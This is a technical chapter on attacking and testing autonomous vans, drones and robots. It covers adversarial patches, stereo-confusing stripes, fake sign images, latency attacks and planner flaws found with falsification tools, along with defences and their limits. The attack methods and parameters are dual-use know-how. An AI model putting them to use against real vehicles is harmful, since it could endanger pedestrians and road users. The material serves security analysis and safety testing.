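Δ*s* = −ε(|*w*₁| + … + |*w*ₙ|)

Suppose a network computes a weighted sum of 100,000 inputs, with weights of size 0.002. Changing each input by 1 per cent of the brightness range, always in the direction that lowers the sum, reduces it by 2. If the logistic function converts the sum to a confidence, this is enough to lower the confidence from 88 per cent to 50 per cent. Random noise of the same strength would typically change the sum by only about 0.006, because most of its effects cancel. This is why a network can classify a grainy image correctly and still fail on a designed one that looks almost perfect.

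A real network is more complicated than a sum, but an attacker who has a copy can calculate its gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the output. Projected gradient descent, a standard attack, repeats one step many times:

*x* ← Π(*x* + α · sign(∇*L*))

Here *L* measures how wrong the network's output is, α is the step size, and Π keeps the total change within the permitted limit. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) applied this attack to 1,000 images from a driving dataset. One detector's accuracy score fell from 30.2 to 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 100.

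This attack changes the digital image, so the attacker needs access to the van's computers. An attacker at the roadside cannot alter every pixel, but can change a small part of the scene as much as a printer allows.

### A patch for many distances

A printed patch looks different in every image as the van approaches. It grows, the angle changes, and it may pass from sunlight into shade. Expectation over transformation is a method of designing a patch that works under all these conditions, by optimising its average effect:

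*p*\* = arg min over *p* of E[*L*(*f*(*A*(*x*, *p*, *t*)), *y*)]

In this formula, *p* is the patch, and *t* is a random combination of distance, angle and lighting. *A* inserts the patch into a scene *x* under those conditions, and *f* is the detector. *y* is the output the attacker wants, and *L* measures how far the actual output is from *y*. The expectation E is an average over all the conditions. In each round, the computer approximates this average by drawing a sample, then changes the patch slightly in the direction that improves the sample's average. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, an earlier attack, ShapeShifter, brought this method to physical attacks on object detectors.

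A good average can conceal a gap. Suppose three patches lower a detector's confidence that it sees a pedestrian, and the threshold is 0.5:

| Patch | At 5 m | At 10 m | At 15 m | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for 5 m only | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Equally effective everywhere | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Very effective at short range | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

The method would choose the last patch because it has the lowest average. But with that patch, the detector still finds the pedestrian at 15 metres, where a slow van has room to stop. Only the middle patch hides the pedestrian throughout.

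### Hiding, inventing, mislabelling and displacing

A misled detector can make four kinds of error, with different consequences for the van:

| Error | What the software reports | What the van may do |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding | An empty road where a pedestrian is crossing | Drive on |
| Inventing | A stop sign where there is only a poster | Brake hard in moving traffic |
| Mislabelling | A car that is really a pedestrian | Predict the wrong movement |
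| Displacing | A stationary lorry farther away than it is | Brake too late |

Other patterns mainly slow perception down, and written words can act as instructions to a robot whose model reads text.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a simple test of hiding a pedestrian from a detector with a printed patch. The pedestrian wore a sheet of A4 paper on the chest while a phone recorded the view from a car approaching at about 7 km/h. The detector found the pedestrian with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but failed completely to do so when the patch was printed on it. The test used only one pedestrian and one slow car, so it is weak evidence about city traffic, and the paper acknowledges that lighting and position may have varied between recordings.

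Displacing an object can be effective against a drone that follows a person. Many such drones keep their distance by keeping the box around the person at a constant size. The box is inversely proportional to the distance, so if a pattern shrinks it to a fraction *s* of its proper size, the drone moves closer until the size looks right again. It then settles at

*Z* = *s* · *Z*₀

where *Z*₀ is the distance it is meant to keep. With *s* = 0.6, a drone that should stay 10 metres away stops at 6 metres. To bring it closer still, the pattern has to shrink the box further during the approach.

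In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed such a pattern on an umbrella, which the person being followed can point at the drone. In flights with a drone they had built, using tracking models they knew, the umbrella always pulled it close enough for somebody to capture it, attack its sensors at short range or make it crash. They also used the attack to capture or crash three commercial drones, the DJI Mini 4 Pro, DJI NEO and HoverAir X1, without knowledge of their software. This is stronger evidence than a misread image, because the drones acted on the error and the attack kept working as the drones moved.

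### Stripes that change the distance

Some patterns displace objects without any optimisation. A stereo camera has two lenses side by side and calculates distance from the difference between their images. This difference, the disparity *d*, is large for a nearby object and small for a distant one:

*Z* = *f* · *b* / *d*

*f* is the focal length in pixels and *b* is the distance between the lenses. *DepthWorld* (2026), for instance, uses this formula to obtain depth from the ZED 2 stereo cameras in a robotics dataset. To find *d*, the software takes a small block of one image and searches the corresponding row of the other for the best match.

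If the block contains stripes that repeat every *P* pixels, it matches in several places, and each match gives a different distance:

*Z*′ = *f* · *b* / (*d* + *kP*), where *k* is a whole number

For a stereo camera with focal length *f* = 1,000 pixels and baseline *b* = 12 centimetres, a lorry 10 metres away has a disparity of 12 pixels. If the lorry has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, they also match at 8 and 16 pixels, so the camera could place the lorry at 15 or 7.5 metres. The same 4-pixel error can therefore make the lorry appear 5 metres farther away or 2.5 metres closer.

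Engineers have long known about this ambiguity. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists repetitive patterns as a standard difficulty of stereo matching, along with plain surfaces that offer too little to match. But Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusion of Depth* that an attacker can finely control the false distance. They trace the weakness to the way stereo cameras sample pixels and calibrate their images. A stripe's edge usually falls somewhere within a pixel, so the two cameras record slightly different greys, and calibration resamples both images. These small differences can make a false match score higher than the true one.

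The attack needs no adversarial machine learning, so the attacker does not need a copy of the network or its gradients. It worked on two widely used matching algorithms, BM and SGBM, and on three neural networks, PSMNet, MoCha-Stereo and UniMatch. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also tested SGM-DDC, which combines stereo images with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, an attacker could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

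In a driving test with a real vehicle, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and the software judged part of that car to be closer than it was, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). In the CARLA driving simulator, the attack worked at speeds up to 40 km/h, at which a vehicle travels 5.6 metres in half a second. Unnecessary braking mainly endangers the traffic behind. Making an obstacle seem 20 metres farther away could be worse, since the vehicle might brake too late, but demonstrating this camera error does not prove that a collision would follow.

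A fence or another row of regularly spaced objects can cause the same error by accident, and even a small pattern is enough if it is in the right place. The weakness is therefore a performance limit as well as a route for attack. A risk assessment that assumes the attacker needs machine-learning skills would underestimate how feasible the attack is.

Existing defences did not work, so Bhupathiraju and colleagues developed one that uses the similarity scores that matching already produces. An ordinary surface has one clearly best match, while stripes produce several that are almost equally good. The software can recognise this ambiguity and suppress the false depth. The team also changed the neural networks to respond differently to repeated patterns, instead of just training them on more examples. A manufacturer still has to decide what the van does when part of the depth image is unreliable,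 and the van must not treat a missing value as empty road.

Earlier stereo attacks needed carefully optimised designs. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that repeating an optimised texture worked poorly once printed, but that adding regular gaps between the repeats made it much more effective, including against a RealSense camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered a whole vehicle with a texture that blended it into the background. In tests, this caused a complete driving system to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. When He and colleagues scratched one lens of a commercial stereo camera, it measured a surface 21 metres away as about 2 metres away, even though the other lens was undamaged.

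### Commercial vehicles and their memory

Most success rates for attacks on traffic sign recognition come from tests on research models whose details the attacker knows. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) tested published attacks on commercial vehicles' sign recognition. The attacks could reliably deceive certain functions, but this did not generalise, and overall success rates were much lower than expected.

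One likely reason is that commercial systems keep a recognised sign, such as a speed limit, in memory until the vehicle has passed the sign's position, even if later images do not show it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to make the detector miss it in every image, whereas one who wants to invent a sign may only need to fool the detector briefly.

Suppose an attack works in a fraction *q* of the images, independently each time, and the van takes *n* images as it approaches. If a single detection is enough for the software to remember the sign, the chances of success are

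P(hiding) = *q*ⁿ and P(inventing) = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If a vehicle takes 20 images as it approaches and its software accepts a sign after one detection, a hiding attack must work in every image, while an inventing attack needs to work in only one. Assuming errors are independent between images, a hiding attack that works in 90 per cent of images succeeds in 12 per cent of approaches, and an inventing attack that works in 10 per cent of images succeeds in 88 per cent. The difference is probably smaller in practice, because successive images look alike and tend to produce the same errors. A manufacturer can make signs harder to invent by requiring several detections, but this delays the recognition of real signs.

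This arithmetic suggests that the low overall rate in commercial vehicles is reassuring mainly about hidden signs. Ma and colleagues focused on invented signs, using an image generator to create pictures that resemble logos or street art but that a detector recognises as a particular sign. The pictures made two production vehicles from different brands display a false 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign in 97 per cent of runs.

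The researchers drove past the picture ten times in each scenario, on a sunny afternoon, with the picture in front of the vehicle or off to the side. After each run, they moved the vehicle away and made sure that it no longer registered the sign, so that one success would not count again in later runs. An observer watched the display, so the tests show what the vehicles recognised, not whether they would have braked.

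The attack works on unfamiliar vehicles because it transfers well between models. Ma and colleagues designed their false stop sign using one detector, and it succeeded in 83 per cent of simulated cases on average across eight detectors. An older attack that adjusted individual pixels succeeded in 99 per cent of cases on the detector it was made for, but mostly in less than 7 per cent on the others. The new pictures also took 27 minutes to make instead of 47, because images from the generator needed less optimisation over distances and angles.

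In a simulator, the new picture made a vehicle stop in all ten runs, while the older attacks never did. The detector recognised the new picture from as far as 30 metres, but recognised one of the older pictures only from about 15 metres, too late to affect the vehicle's decision. Only 21 per cent of human participants thought the new picture showed a real stop sign, although fewer than half, 41 per cent, considered it likely to appear in daily life.

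A detector can misread many images without making the vehicle move wrongly. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), pedestrians walked together so that the patterns they carried formed one larger patch. In several tests, the detector often reported a stop sign instead of pedestrians, yet the vehicle did not stop. The paper leaves the reason for future work. A carmaker should measure both how many images the detector misreads and whether the vehicle brakes.

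An attacker can also exploit a system's memory. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes Tracker Hijacking, an attack that disturbs only a few images but causes a long-lasting error in the software that follows objects from one image to the next. Remembering a pedestrian who disappears behind a parked car makes the van safer, but the van can also remember a false position or direction.

### Consistency checks and adaptive attacks

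A vehicle can check for contradictions between successive images, between cameras, or between a reported object and how such an object should behave. PercepGuard, described in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), checks an object's label against its movement. A second network classifies the object using only how its bounding box changes over time. If the detector has labelled a car as a pedestrian, the two labels differ.

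This check works less well against displacement. A person walking away from a drone also produces a gradually shrinking box, so the umbrella's effect can look like ordinary movement. Xie and colleagues designed the false boxes to be consistent over time and space, and report that their attack bypassed current consistency checks. An independent distance measurement could show that the shrinking box is false, but a small drone would have to carry another sensor, and a striped pattern might fool a stereo camera too.

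*AD²* (2026) trains a network to detect inconsistencies between cameras whose views overlap and between successive images. This is well suited to detecting an intruder who alters the data from one camera. A roadside poster is harder to detect because it is a real object that appears in both cameras' images and stays in the same place. Any inconsistency has to come from how the software interprets the scene.

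Chen and colleagues therefore compare two interpretations of the same image. One network draws boxes around objects and another outlines their exact shapes. A box and a shape match if they overlap sufficiently and carry the same label. If *C*₁ is the share of boxes with a match and *C*₂ the share of shapes with one, the consistency score is

*C* = 2*C*₁*C*₂ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂)

Suppose one network reports ten objects and the other eight, and six of them match. Then *C*₁ is 0.6, *C*₂ is 0.75 and the score is 0.67. The detector raises an alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

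The best pairs of networks identified attacked images almost perfectly. Surprisingly, these pairs had similar designs. An attack on one network also disrupted the other but produced different false objects in each, which lowered the score. Chen and colleagues also report detecting in real time a printed patch aimed at traffic signs, although their main experiments altered digital images.

They then tried an adaptive attack, meaning one designed by somebody who knows the defence. It tries to deceive both networks and to make their errors agree:

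| Attack | Accuracy of the boxes | Accuracy of the shapes | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the box network only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On both, without making them agree | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, making them agree | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The adaptive attack remained nearly as effective, leaving both networks almost useless. The score rose to 0.52, still well below that of a normal image. Even against the strongest version of the attack, the defence had a 95 per cent chance of giving a randomly chosen clean image a higher score than an attacked one. Chen and colleagues think the attack could be improved, so a better version might lower this figure.

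Like the detector for laser interference, this check would have to analyze several images together to avoid frequent false alarms, which gives a brief attack more time to work before the check detects it.

Another approach is to make the detector itself more robust. Chen and colleagues tested RobustDet, which does this by changing the network's design. It raised accuracy under attack from 0.18 to 6.2 but lowered accuracy on normal images from 30.2 to 19.8, so a van using it would miss more objects in normal driving. He and colleagues tried adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, against their lens scratches. The defence stopped working once they re-optimised the scratches for the hardened network.

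The stereo attack on SGM-DDC shows that adding LiDAR does not automatically provide an independent check, because a network that merges the two sources may pass on a false stereo distance. To detect the contradiction, the van's software has to compare the LiDAR and stereo distances before merging them, and have a safe response ready if they disagree.

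## Planning and timing: performance limits that need no break-in

When a van's sensors disagree, braking is usually the safest response, but some attackers only want the van to stop. A thief might want a parcel van to stop in a quiet street, and a competitor might want the operator's customers to wait. Neither has to falsify a measurement or alter a program if the van already stops unnecessarily.

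An adversary can exploit a performance limit without breaking into the system. The limit may come from overcautious planning, slow computation, or driving conditions at the edge of what the engineers designed for.

### Boxes beside an empty road

Self-driving companies have good reason to make their vehicles cautious, since a single fatal crash can end the business. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for flaws that make a vehicle too cautious, so that it stops or gives up a manoeuvre unnecessarily. They assumed an attacker who only places ordinary objects near the road, or drives or walks there without breaking traffic rules. They found nine such flaws in two versions of Baidu's Apollo and one of Autoware.

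One of them concerns the space that Apollo 5.0 keeps between the vehicle and stationary objects. The software subtracts a buffer of 0.4 metres on each side where an object stands close to the lane. In a narrow urban lane of 2.7 metres with a cardboard box just outside each edge, this leaves

2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 metres

Apollo's default vehicle is 2.11 metres wide, so the software classifies the lane as blocked. If the road has only one lane, the vehicle stops and stays there, although nothing is in its way.

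Autoware's larger buffer of 1.2 metres causes the same problem on wider roads. In a simulator running the complete Autoware system, the vehicle stopped about 10 metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. Wan and colleagues confirmed from the code that it would never have moved on.

Other flaws come from misjudging what people and vehicles intend to do:

| Situation | What the attacker does | What Apollo does |
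|---|---|---|
| Crossroads where every driver must stop | Parks bicycles beside the road | Waits for the bicycles to go first |
| Lane change | Follows the vehicle closely | Treats the follower as blocking the next lane, and misses its turn |
| Pedestrian crossing | Walks away from the crossing | Brakes hard |
| Lorry blocking the lane | Parks another vehicle in front of the lorry | Stays behind the lorry |

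After the missed turn, the vehicle has to plan a detour, and the attacker can follow it and repeat the attack. Hard braking can also cause a rear-end collision, so these flaws can injure people as well as delay deliveries.

One of the nine flaws was probably a programming mistake. The other eight came from rules the developers had deliberately made cautious, which makes these flaws difficult to repair. A smaller buffer would get the van past the boxes but leave less room for a child who steps off the kerb. Wan and colleagues suggest adjusting the buffer to the vehicle's speed. If the van slowed to walking pace and reduced its buffer to 0.25 metres, it would have 2.2 metres and could creep through, so the boxes would only delay it.

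The evidence is strongest for the planning software. During the search, Wan and colleagues gave the planners the true position of every object, so perception errors could not cause a stop. They then drove a real car by hand past a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside a marked lane 3.5 metres wide. The LiDAR software detected both objects in every recorded frame, and Autoware's planner returned a stop decision every time. But the planner did not control the car, and the software is now several years old. All three planners also followed hand-written rules, and a learned planner might have no fixed buffer for an engineer to find and change.

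A remote operator could tell a stranded van to drive on, but this does not always work. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo robotaxi that got stuck beside traffic cones that were not blocking its path. The car called for remote help twice, which made matters worse, and a roadside crew had to come. The passenger was delayed by more than ten minutes. Waymo did not publish the cause, but the car's display showed its surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspect the planner.

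### What a delay costs at 15 metres per second

A van can also make the right decision too late. At speed *v*, with a delay *t* before braking and a deceleration *a*, it needs a stopping distance of

*s* = *v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*)

Take a van travelling at 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h, that can brake at 6 metres per second squared:

| Delay | Travelled before braking | Travelled while braking | Total |
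|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 18.75 m | 18.75 m |
| 0.2 s | 3 m | 18.75 m | 21.75 m |
| 1.2 s | 18 m | 18.75 m | 36.75 m |

Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 25 metres ahead. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the van stops 3.25 metres short. With a delay of 1.2 seconds, it has only 7 metres left for braking and hits the pedestrian at about 43 km/h. The longest delay that still avoids a collision is

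*t* = (25 − 18.75) / 15 ≈ 0.42 seconds

This delay has to cover everything from the camera's exposure to the first movement of the brakes. If a van normally takes 0.2 seconds to respond, an attacker who adds 0.25 seconds uses up all of the permitted delay.

### How a picture can slow a computer down

Most of a neural network takes the same time to run on every image, but some of the steps after it take longer when the network reports more objects. A latency attack exploits this by giving the software so much extra work that its output is late. The attacker uses the same kind of pattern that can hide a pedestrian or create a false one, but optimises it to produce as many false objects as possible.

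The first such step is non-maximum suppression, which removes duplicate boxes around the same object. In the worst case it compares every pair of boxes, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* boxes. A hundred boxes need 4,950 comparisons, and 10,000 need about 50 million.

The second is tracking, which matches the objects in each new image with those in earlier images. With *M* known objects and *N* new detections, the tracker must consider *M* × *N* pairs. False objects stay in its memory for a while after they disappear, so *M* and the tracker's workload grow from image to image.

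*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the measured results. An attack called Groundswell increased the number of boxes from 101 to about 19,000, but total processing time rose only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds. SlowTrack, which targets the tracker, slowed camera perception by a factor of 28 on average. In a simulator with Apollo, the vehicle crashed in about 95 per cent of runs under SlowTrack, compared with about 30 per cent under earlier attacks.

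Both attacks altered digital images, so a real attacker would first have to break into the van. Projected light can reach the camera from outside. *SlowPerception* (2024) reports that a projector caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds across several perception systems and scenes. At 15 metres per second, the van would travel 37.5 metres in that time. Purdue University's *Purdue researchers uncover vulnerability in autonomous vehicle vision systems* reports that another projector attack, DetStorm, delayed decisions by up to 8.1 seconds by choosing from a stored set of patterns as the scene changed. Daylight makes projected light less visible, so these attacks probably work best at dusk or at night.

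Delays between sensors can also cause errors, but the attack that Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) describe in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* requires access to the vehicle's internal network.

### When a slow component makes the van late

A component can become hundreds of times slower without making the van much later. SlowTrack slowed the tracker by a factor of 454 on average, but the whole camera system by only 28. The survey by Gu and colleagues explains the difference with a simple model. If a component normally takes a share *f* of the total time and an attack slows it by a factor *A*, the total time grows by a factor of

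1 + *f*·(*A* − 1)

SlowTrack's two averages fit a tracker that normally takes about 6 per cent of the time. With a normal total time *T* and a deadline *D*, the van is late only if

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*

For the pedestrian 25 metres ahead, *D* is 0.42 seconds and *T* is 0.2 seconds. The attacker has to slow tracking by a factor of about 23 if it normally takes 5 per cent of *T*, or by a factor of 3.2 if it takes half. A manufacturer can calculate this threshold before anyone has designed an attack, so it is more useful in a risk assessment than a published slowdown on somebody else's hardware.

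The effect of these attacks depends heavily on hardware and software settings. EVADE, an independent re-test described in the survey, examined four published attacks on non-maximum suppression, using 15 versions of one family of detectors and seven hardware platforms. The attacks did not transfer between versions, so an attacker would have to know which version the van uses. The detectors also limit how many boxes they pass on. No attack could produce enough boxes to exceed a time budget of 100 to 500 milliseconds when a graphics processor did the suppression, but an older detector could still take 2 seconds on an ordinary processor. EVADE did not test DetStorm, whose code is not public, so the re-test's results do not cover the projector attacks.

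Newer detectors do without non-maximum suppression altogether. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackFlood*, tested three of them on a small computer of the kind used in robots and vehicles. The attack left the detectors' own running time unchanged but flooded the tracker with false objects. The researchers set a deadline of 33 milliseconds per image, which corresponds to 30 images a second:

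| Largest change to a pixel, out of 255 levels | Tracker | Total time compared with normal | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, the usual limit in such research | ByteTrack | 1.09 to 1.47 times | None |
| 32, a stress test | ByteTrack | 1.9 to 6.9 times | Up to 62 per cent |
| 32, a stress test | OC-SORT | 2.2 to 13.5 times | 72 to 100 per cent |

The attacker in these tests knows the detector and can alter the image between the camera and the computer. The TrackFlood results therefore show that removing one slow step moves the problem to the next, but they do not show that an attacker at the roadside could exploit it.

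Even in the worst stress test, processing an image took only about 0.1 seconds, during which the van travels 1.5 metres. The danger is greater if the software processes every image in order. If 30 images arrive each second and the software processes only 10, the image it is working on is about 0.7 seconds old after one second and 1.3 seconds old after two. A van that discards old images and takes the newest one avoids this backlog.

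### Limits on the work, and what they cost

A defender can limit how many objects a slow step has to process, but the limit must be applied before that step, because a later one protects only the steps after it. One of EVADE's defences cut the number of boxes leaving non-maximum suppression from as many as 300 to fewer than 10, but the computer had already compared the boxes by then, as noted in the survey.

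Limits inside the tracker work better. Under the SlowTrack attack, a defence called TrackShield reduced tracking time from 140 to 6 milliseconds and the share of images that missed their deadlines from 100 to 0.7 per cent. TrackShield was built for this attack, and an adversary who knows the limits might design false objects that displace real ones.

A strict limit can also discard genuine objects when nobody is attacking. In the TrackFlood tests, Gu and colleagues limited one detector to ten detections per image. This almost eliminated a slowdown of only 8 per cent, but it discarded 58 per cent of the detections in normal images. At a busy crossing, one of those could be a pedestrian. The slowdown was also greatest in crowded scenes, where losing objects is most dangerous for the van.

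If the software detects that it is running late, the van can slow down before it finishes computing. At 10 metres per second, the van needs 8.3 metres to stop, which leaves more than 1.6 seconds for computation if the pedestrian is 25 metres away. The attacker can then delay the van's deliveries but is less likely to make it hit anyone. Repeated slowing can still block a road, as an overcautious planner can.

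### Waymo's construction closures

A vehicle's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which its engineers specify that it may drive itself. The boundary is rarely sharp in practice. A van approved for daylight may have to drive into a low sun, and a road that matched the map in the morning may have a different layout by the evening. An adversary may be able to exploit such a condition without creating it, either by waiting for it or by ordering a delivery to an address and at a time where it is expected.

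Waymo's robotaxis publicly revealed such a limit in November 2026, with no known adversary involved. On 5 November, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles added a restriction to Waymo's permit barring driverless operation on freeways. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that vehicles had repeatedly driven into work zones and that one had tried to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Safety problems had already halted Waymo's freeway rides in the state once earlier that year.

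Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the United States. It had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Both the restriction and the pause removed freeways from the operational design domain, which is a quick way to handle a limit that nobody has fixed yet.

It matters for a vulnerability analysis that three vehicles entered the same closure. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018) had warned that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in the same way, possibly at the same time. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver often reads it correctly, but the next vehicle in a fleet runs the same software. An adversary who finds one arrangement of cones that the software misreads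 may therefore be able to stop or misdirect every vehicle in the fleet that passes.

The observed behaviour alone does not identify the cause. The cameras might have missed the cones, the software might have detected them without registering that they closed the road, or the planner might have rated driving on as the best of several bad options. Sparrow and colleagues argue that testers need records of the machine's internal decisions to tell such causes apart. The distinction matters because the robotaxi in the earlier video made the opposite mistake and did not pass cones that left its path open. If Waymo only made its planner more cautious around cones, that could keep some cars out of closed roads but strand others again at cones that do not block their way.

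### Putting a number on safety

Testers cannot drive every possible situation on a test track, and simulating them all is also impractical. A scene with ten properties, each with ten possible values, has 10 billion combinations, which would take 317 years to simulate at one per second. Random sampling does not solve the problem because, as Sparrow and colleagues point out, nobody knows how often an autonomous machine will encounter each combination, even without an adversary choosing them. Testers therefore have to search for the situations that cause trouble.

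A search needs a measure of how close a scenario came to failure. For the pedestrian, testers can use the distance left when the van stops:

*m* = *d* − (*v*·*t* + *v*²/(2*a*))

Here *d* is the distance to the pedestrian when they step into the road. The safety margin is positive if the van stops in time and negative if it would hit the pedestrian. When *d* is 25 metres, the margin is 3.25 metres with a delay of 0.2 seconds and −11.75 metres with a delay of 1.2 seconds. If the van must also keep away from a cyclist, the testers calculate a margin for each requirement and use the smaller one.

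### Falsification

Falsification is a search for a scenario with a negative margin, which disproves the claim that the van is safe. The computer simulates a set of scenarios, keeps those with the smallest margins, changes them slightly and simulates them again. It repeats this until a margin becomes negative or time runs out.

Without restrictions, this search produces useless results. It might place the pedestrian 5 metres in front of the van, where the margin is −16.75 metres and no driver could have stopped. Testers have to limit the search to scenarios that a good system should be able to handle.

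PlanFuzz, the tool Wan and colleagues used to find the nine flaws, applies the same idea to needless stops. Its restrictions come from ordinary driving rules. If every stationary object is off the road and every pedestrian and vehicle stays out of the van's way, the van must not give up its manoeuvre. The tool moves any object that breaks these conditions to the nearest permitted place, then checks whether the planner still continues the manoeuvre.

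Most small changes to a scene do not affect whether the vehicle drives on or stops, so that outcome is a poor guide for the search. PlanFuzz therefore measures how close the program came to the opposite decision. In the example with the boxes, moving them closer to the lane might reduce the free width from 2.7 to 2.3 metres. The vehicle still drives on, but 2.3 metres is closer to the 2.11 metres at which it would stop, so the tool continues in that direction.

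Wan and colleagues tested how much each part of the method contributed, with ten runs of up to 24 hours for each version:

| Search method | Average time to find a flaw |
|---|---|
| Complete PlanFuzz | 46 seconds |
| Random changes instead of a guided search | 208 seconds |
| No correction of objects that break the rules | 165 seconds |
| General-purpose tool that varies a program's input | None found in 24 hours |

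For the flaw with the boxes, guidance reduced the time from 1,278 to 165 seconds. All versions started from scenarios in which PlanFuzz had already found the flaws, which probably favours it. The times are still short enough for a developer to repeat the search after every software update. An attacker can run the same search on open-source software or a stolen copy of a company's program.

### Boundary search

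Boundary search looks for the places where a small change in the scenario changes the outcome, such as from a near miss to a collision. It can help show how close everyday driving comes to a collision, which a falsifier (a tool that searches for failures) may not show even if it finds a hundred collisions. The Department of Defense guidebook includes boundary testing among its methods for planning tests.

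When only one variable changes, a tester can find the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Suppose the van has a delay of 0.2 seconds and the first simulations put the pedestrian at 10, 20, 30 and 40 metres. The van hits the pedestrian in the first two and stops in time in the others, so the boundary lies between 20 and 30 metres. Tests at 25, 22.5, 21.25 and 21.875 metres then narrow it to between 21.25 and 21.875 metres. These eight simulations locate the boundary as precisely as 49 evenly spaced ones would.

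With many variables, the boundary is a surface and halving no longer works. The Range Adversarial Planning Tool, developed at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, uses a statistical model to decide what to simulate next:

1. It simulates a spread of scenarios and scores how well the machine performed in each.
2. It fits a model that predicts the score of untested scenarios and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
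3. It simulates new scenarios where the predicted score changes steeply and the model is still uncertain, then updates the model and repeats.
4. It groups the results by type of behaviour and picks out neighbouring scenarios that belong to different groups.

The third step reduces the number of simulations needed, because the tool runs few where the machine always succeeds or always fails. The fourth gives engineers pairs of nearly identical scenarios with different outcomes. If the van stops for a pedestrian in a grey coat but not for one in a slightly darker coat, the engineers can start by investigating how coat shade affects the van's response.

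The boundary also matters to attackers. A failure that requires five unusual conditions at once is hard to cause, but one that occurs just beyond everyday traffic conditions may require only a cardboard box. Analysts can therefore use the distance from normal driving to the boundary when they rate an attack's feasibility.

### What the simulator leaves out

Both kinds of search inherit the simulator's errors. If the simulator assumes a dry road and a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, the van with a delay of 0.2 seconds can stop for a pedestrian 21.75 metres away. On a wet road, with a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, it needs 31.1 metres. A search that never varies the road surface would place the boundary more than 9 metres too close for a wet road, and would wrongly treat every scenario between those two distances as safe.

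Timing is especially easy to get wrong in simulation. Some simulators pause the simulated world while the driving software calculates, so a latency attack has no effect. Others run the software on a desktop computer much faster than the one in the van. To find late decisions, testers have to run the software on the van's hardware while the simulated traffic keeps moving.

A simulator can also produce failures that would not happen on the road. Wan and colleagues gave the planner perfect object positions so that any flaws they found would be the planner's own, but they could not tell from the simulation whether real sensors would detect the boxes in the same way. They answered that question for one flaw with their drive past the box and the bin. Repeating a few of the most serious results on a closed track takes much less work than redesigning a planner to fix a failure that exists only in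 the simulator. These repeat tests do not reveal failures that the simulator missed, and Wan and colleagues note that their method cannot prove that none remain.

### Vulnerability or safety defect?

A box that an attacker places beside a road affects the van in the same way as litter there. Wan and colleagues accept that the flaws they study are also safety problems, but concentrate on those that attackers can trigger, for example with boxes, bicycles and cars. They leave out conditions such as the weather and the position of buildings. This distinction helps testers decide what to test first, but an attacker can also wait for fog or choose a street where a building is awkwardly placed.

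The label affects how engineers judge the risk. If boxes happen to lie in a bad position on one trip in 100,000, a fleet that makes 20,000 trips a day would have one stranded van every five days, and a safety team might reasonably accept that. But if somebody deliberately puts two boxes in that position on a street the vans use ten times a day, ten vans may get stuck there in one day.

Whether a performance limit is classed as a vulnerability or a safety defect also affects who has to act. If the manufacturer treats it as a vulnerability, it belongs in the risk assessment under UN Regulation 155, but if it counts only as a safety defect, the security team may never hear of it. However, people can act on a safety defect without considering an attacker. California restricted Waymo's permit because the vehicles posed a hazard, and it would have gained nothing by waiting for proof that someone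 could cause that hazard on purpose.

A planner that can pass the boxes slowly works whether they are an attack or innocent litter, so the safety team should usually design the repair. The security team should then test it against someone who moves the boxes after reading about the change. Security teams may instead favour teaching the vehicle to recognise suspicious arrangements of roadside objects, as Wan and colleagues suggest. This might help an operator to call the police, but the van would remain stuck behind innocent litter.

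## Software and networks: how an intrusion becomes a command

An attacker who can send messages to the van's brake unit can stop the van without cardboard boxes or a projector. Reaching the brake unit usually takes several steps. A flaw in a phone app, a radio link or an update server gives the attacker control of one computer, which may have nothing to do with driving. Analysts therefore trace the route from that computer to a message that moves the machine. If something blocks the route, the company may lose only data.

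### Ways in

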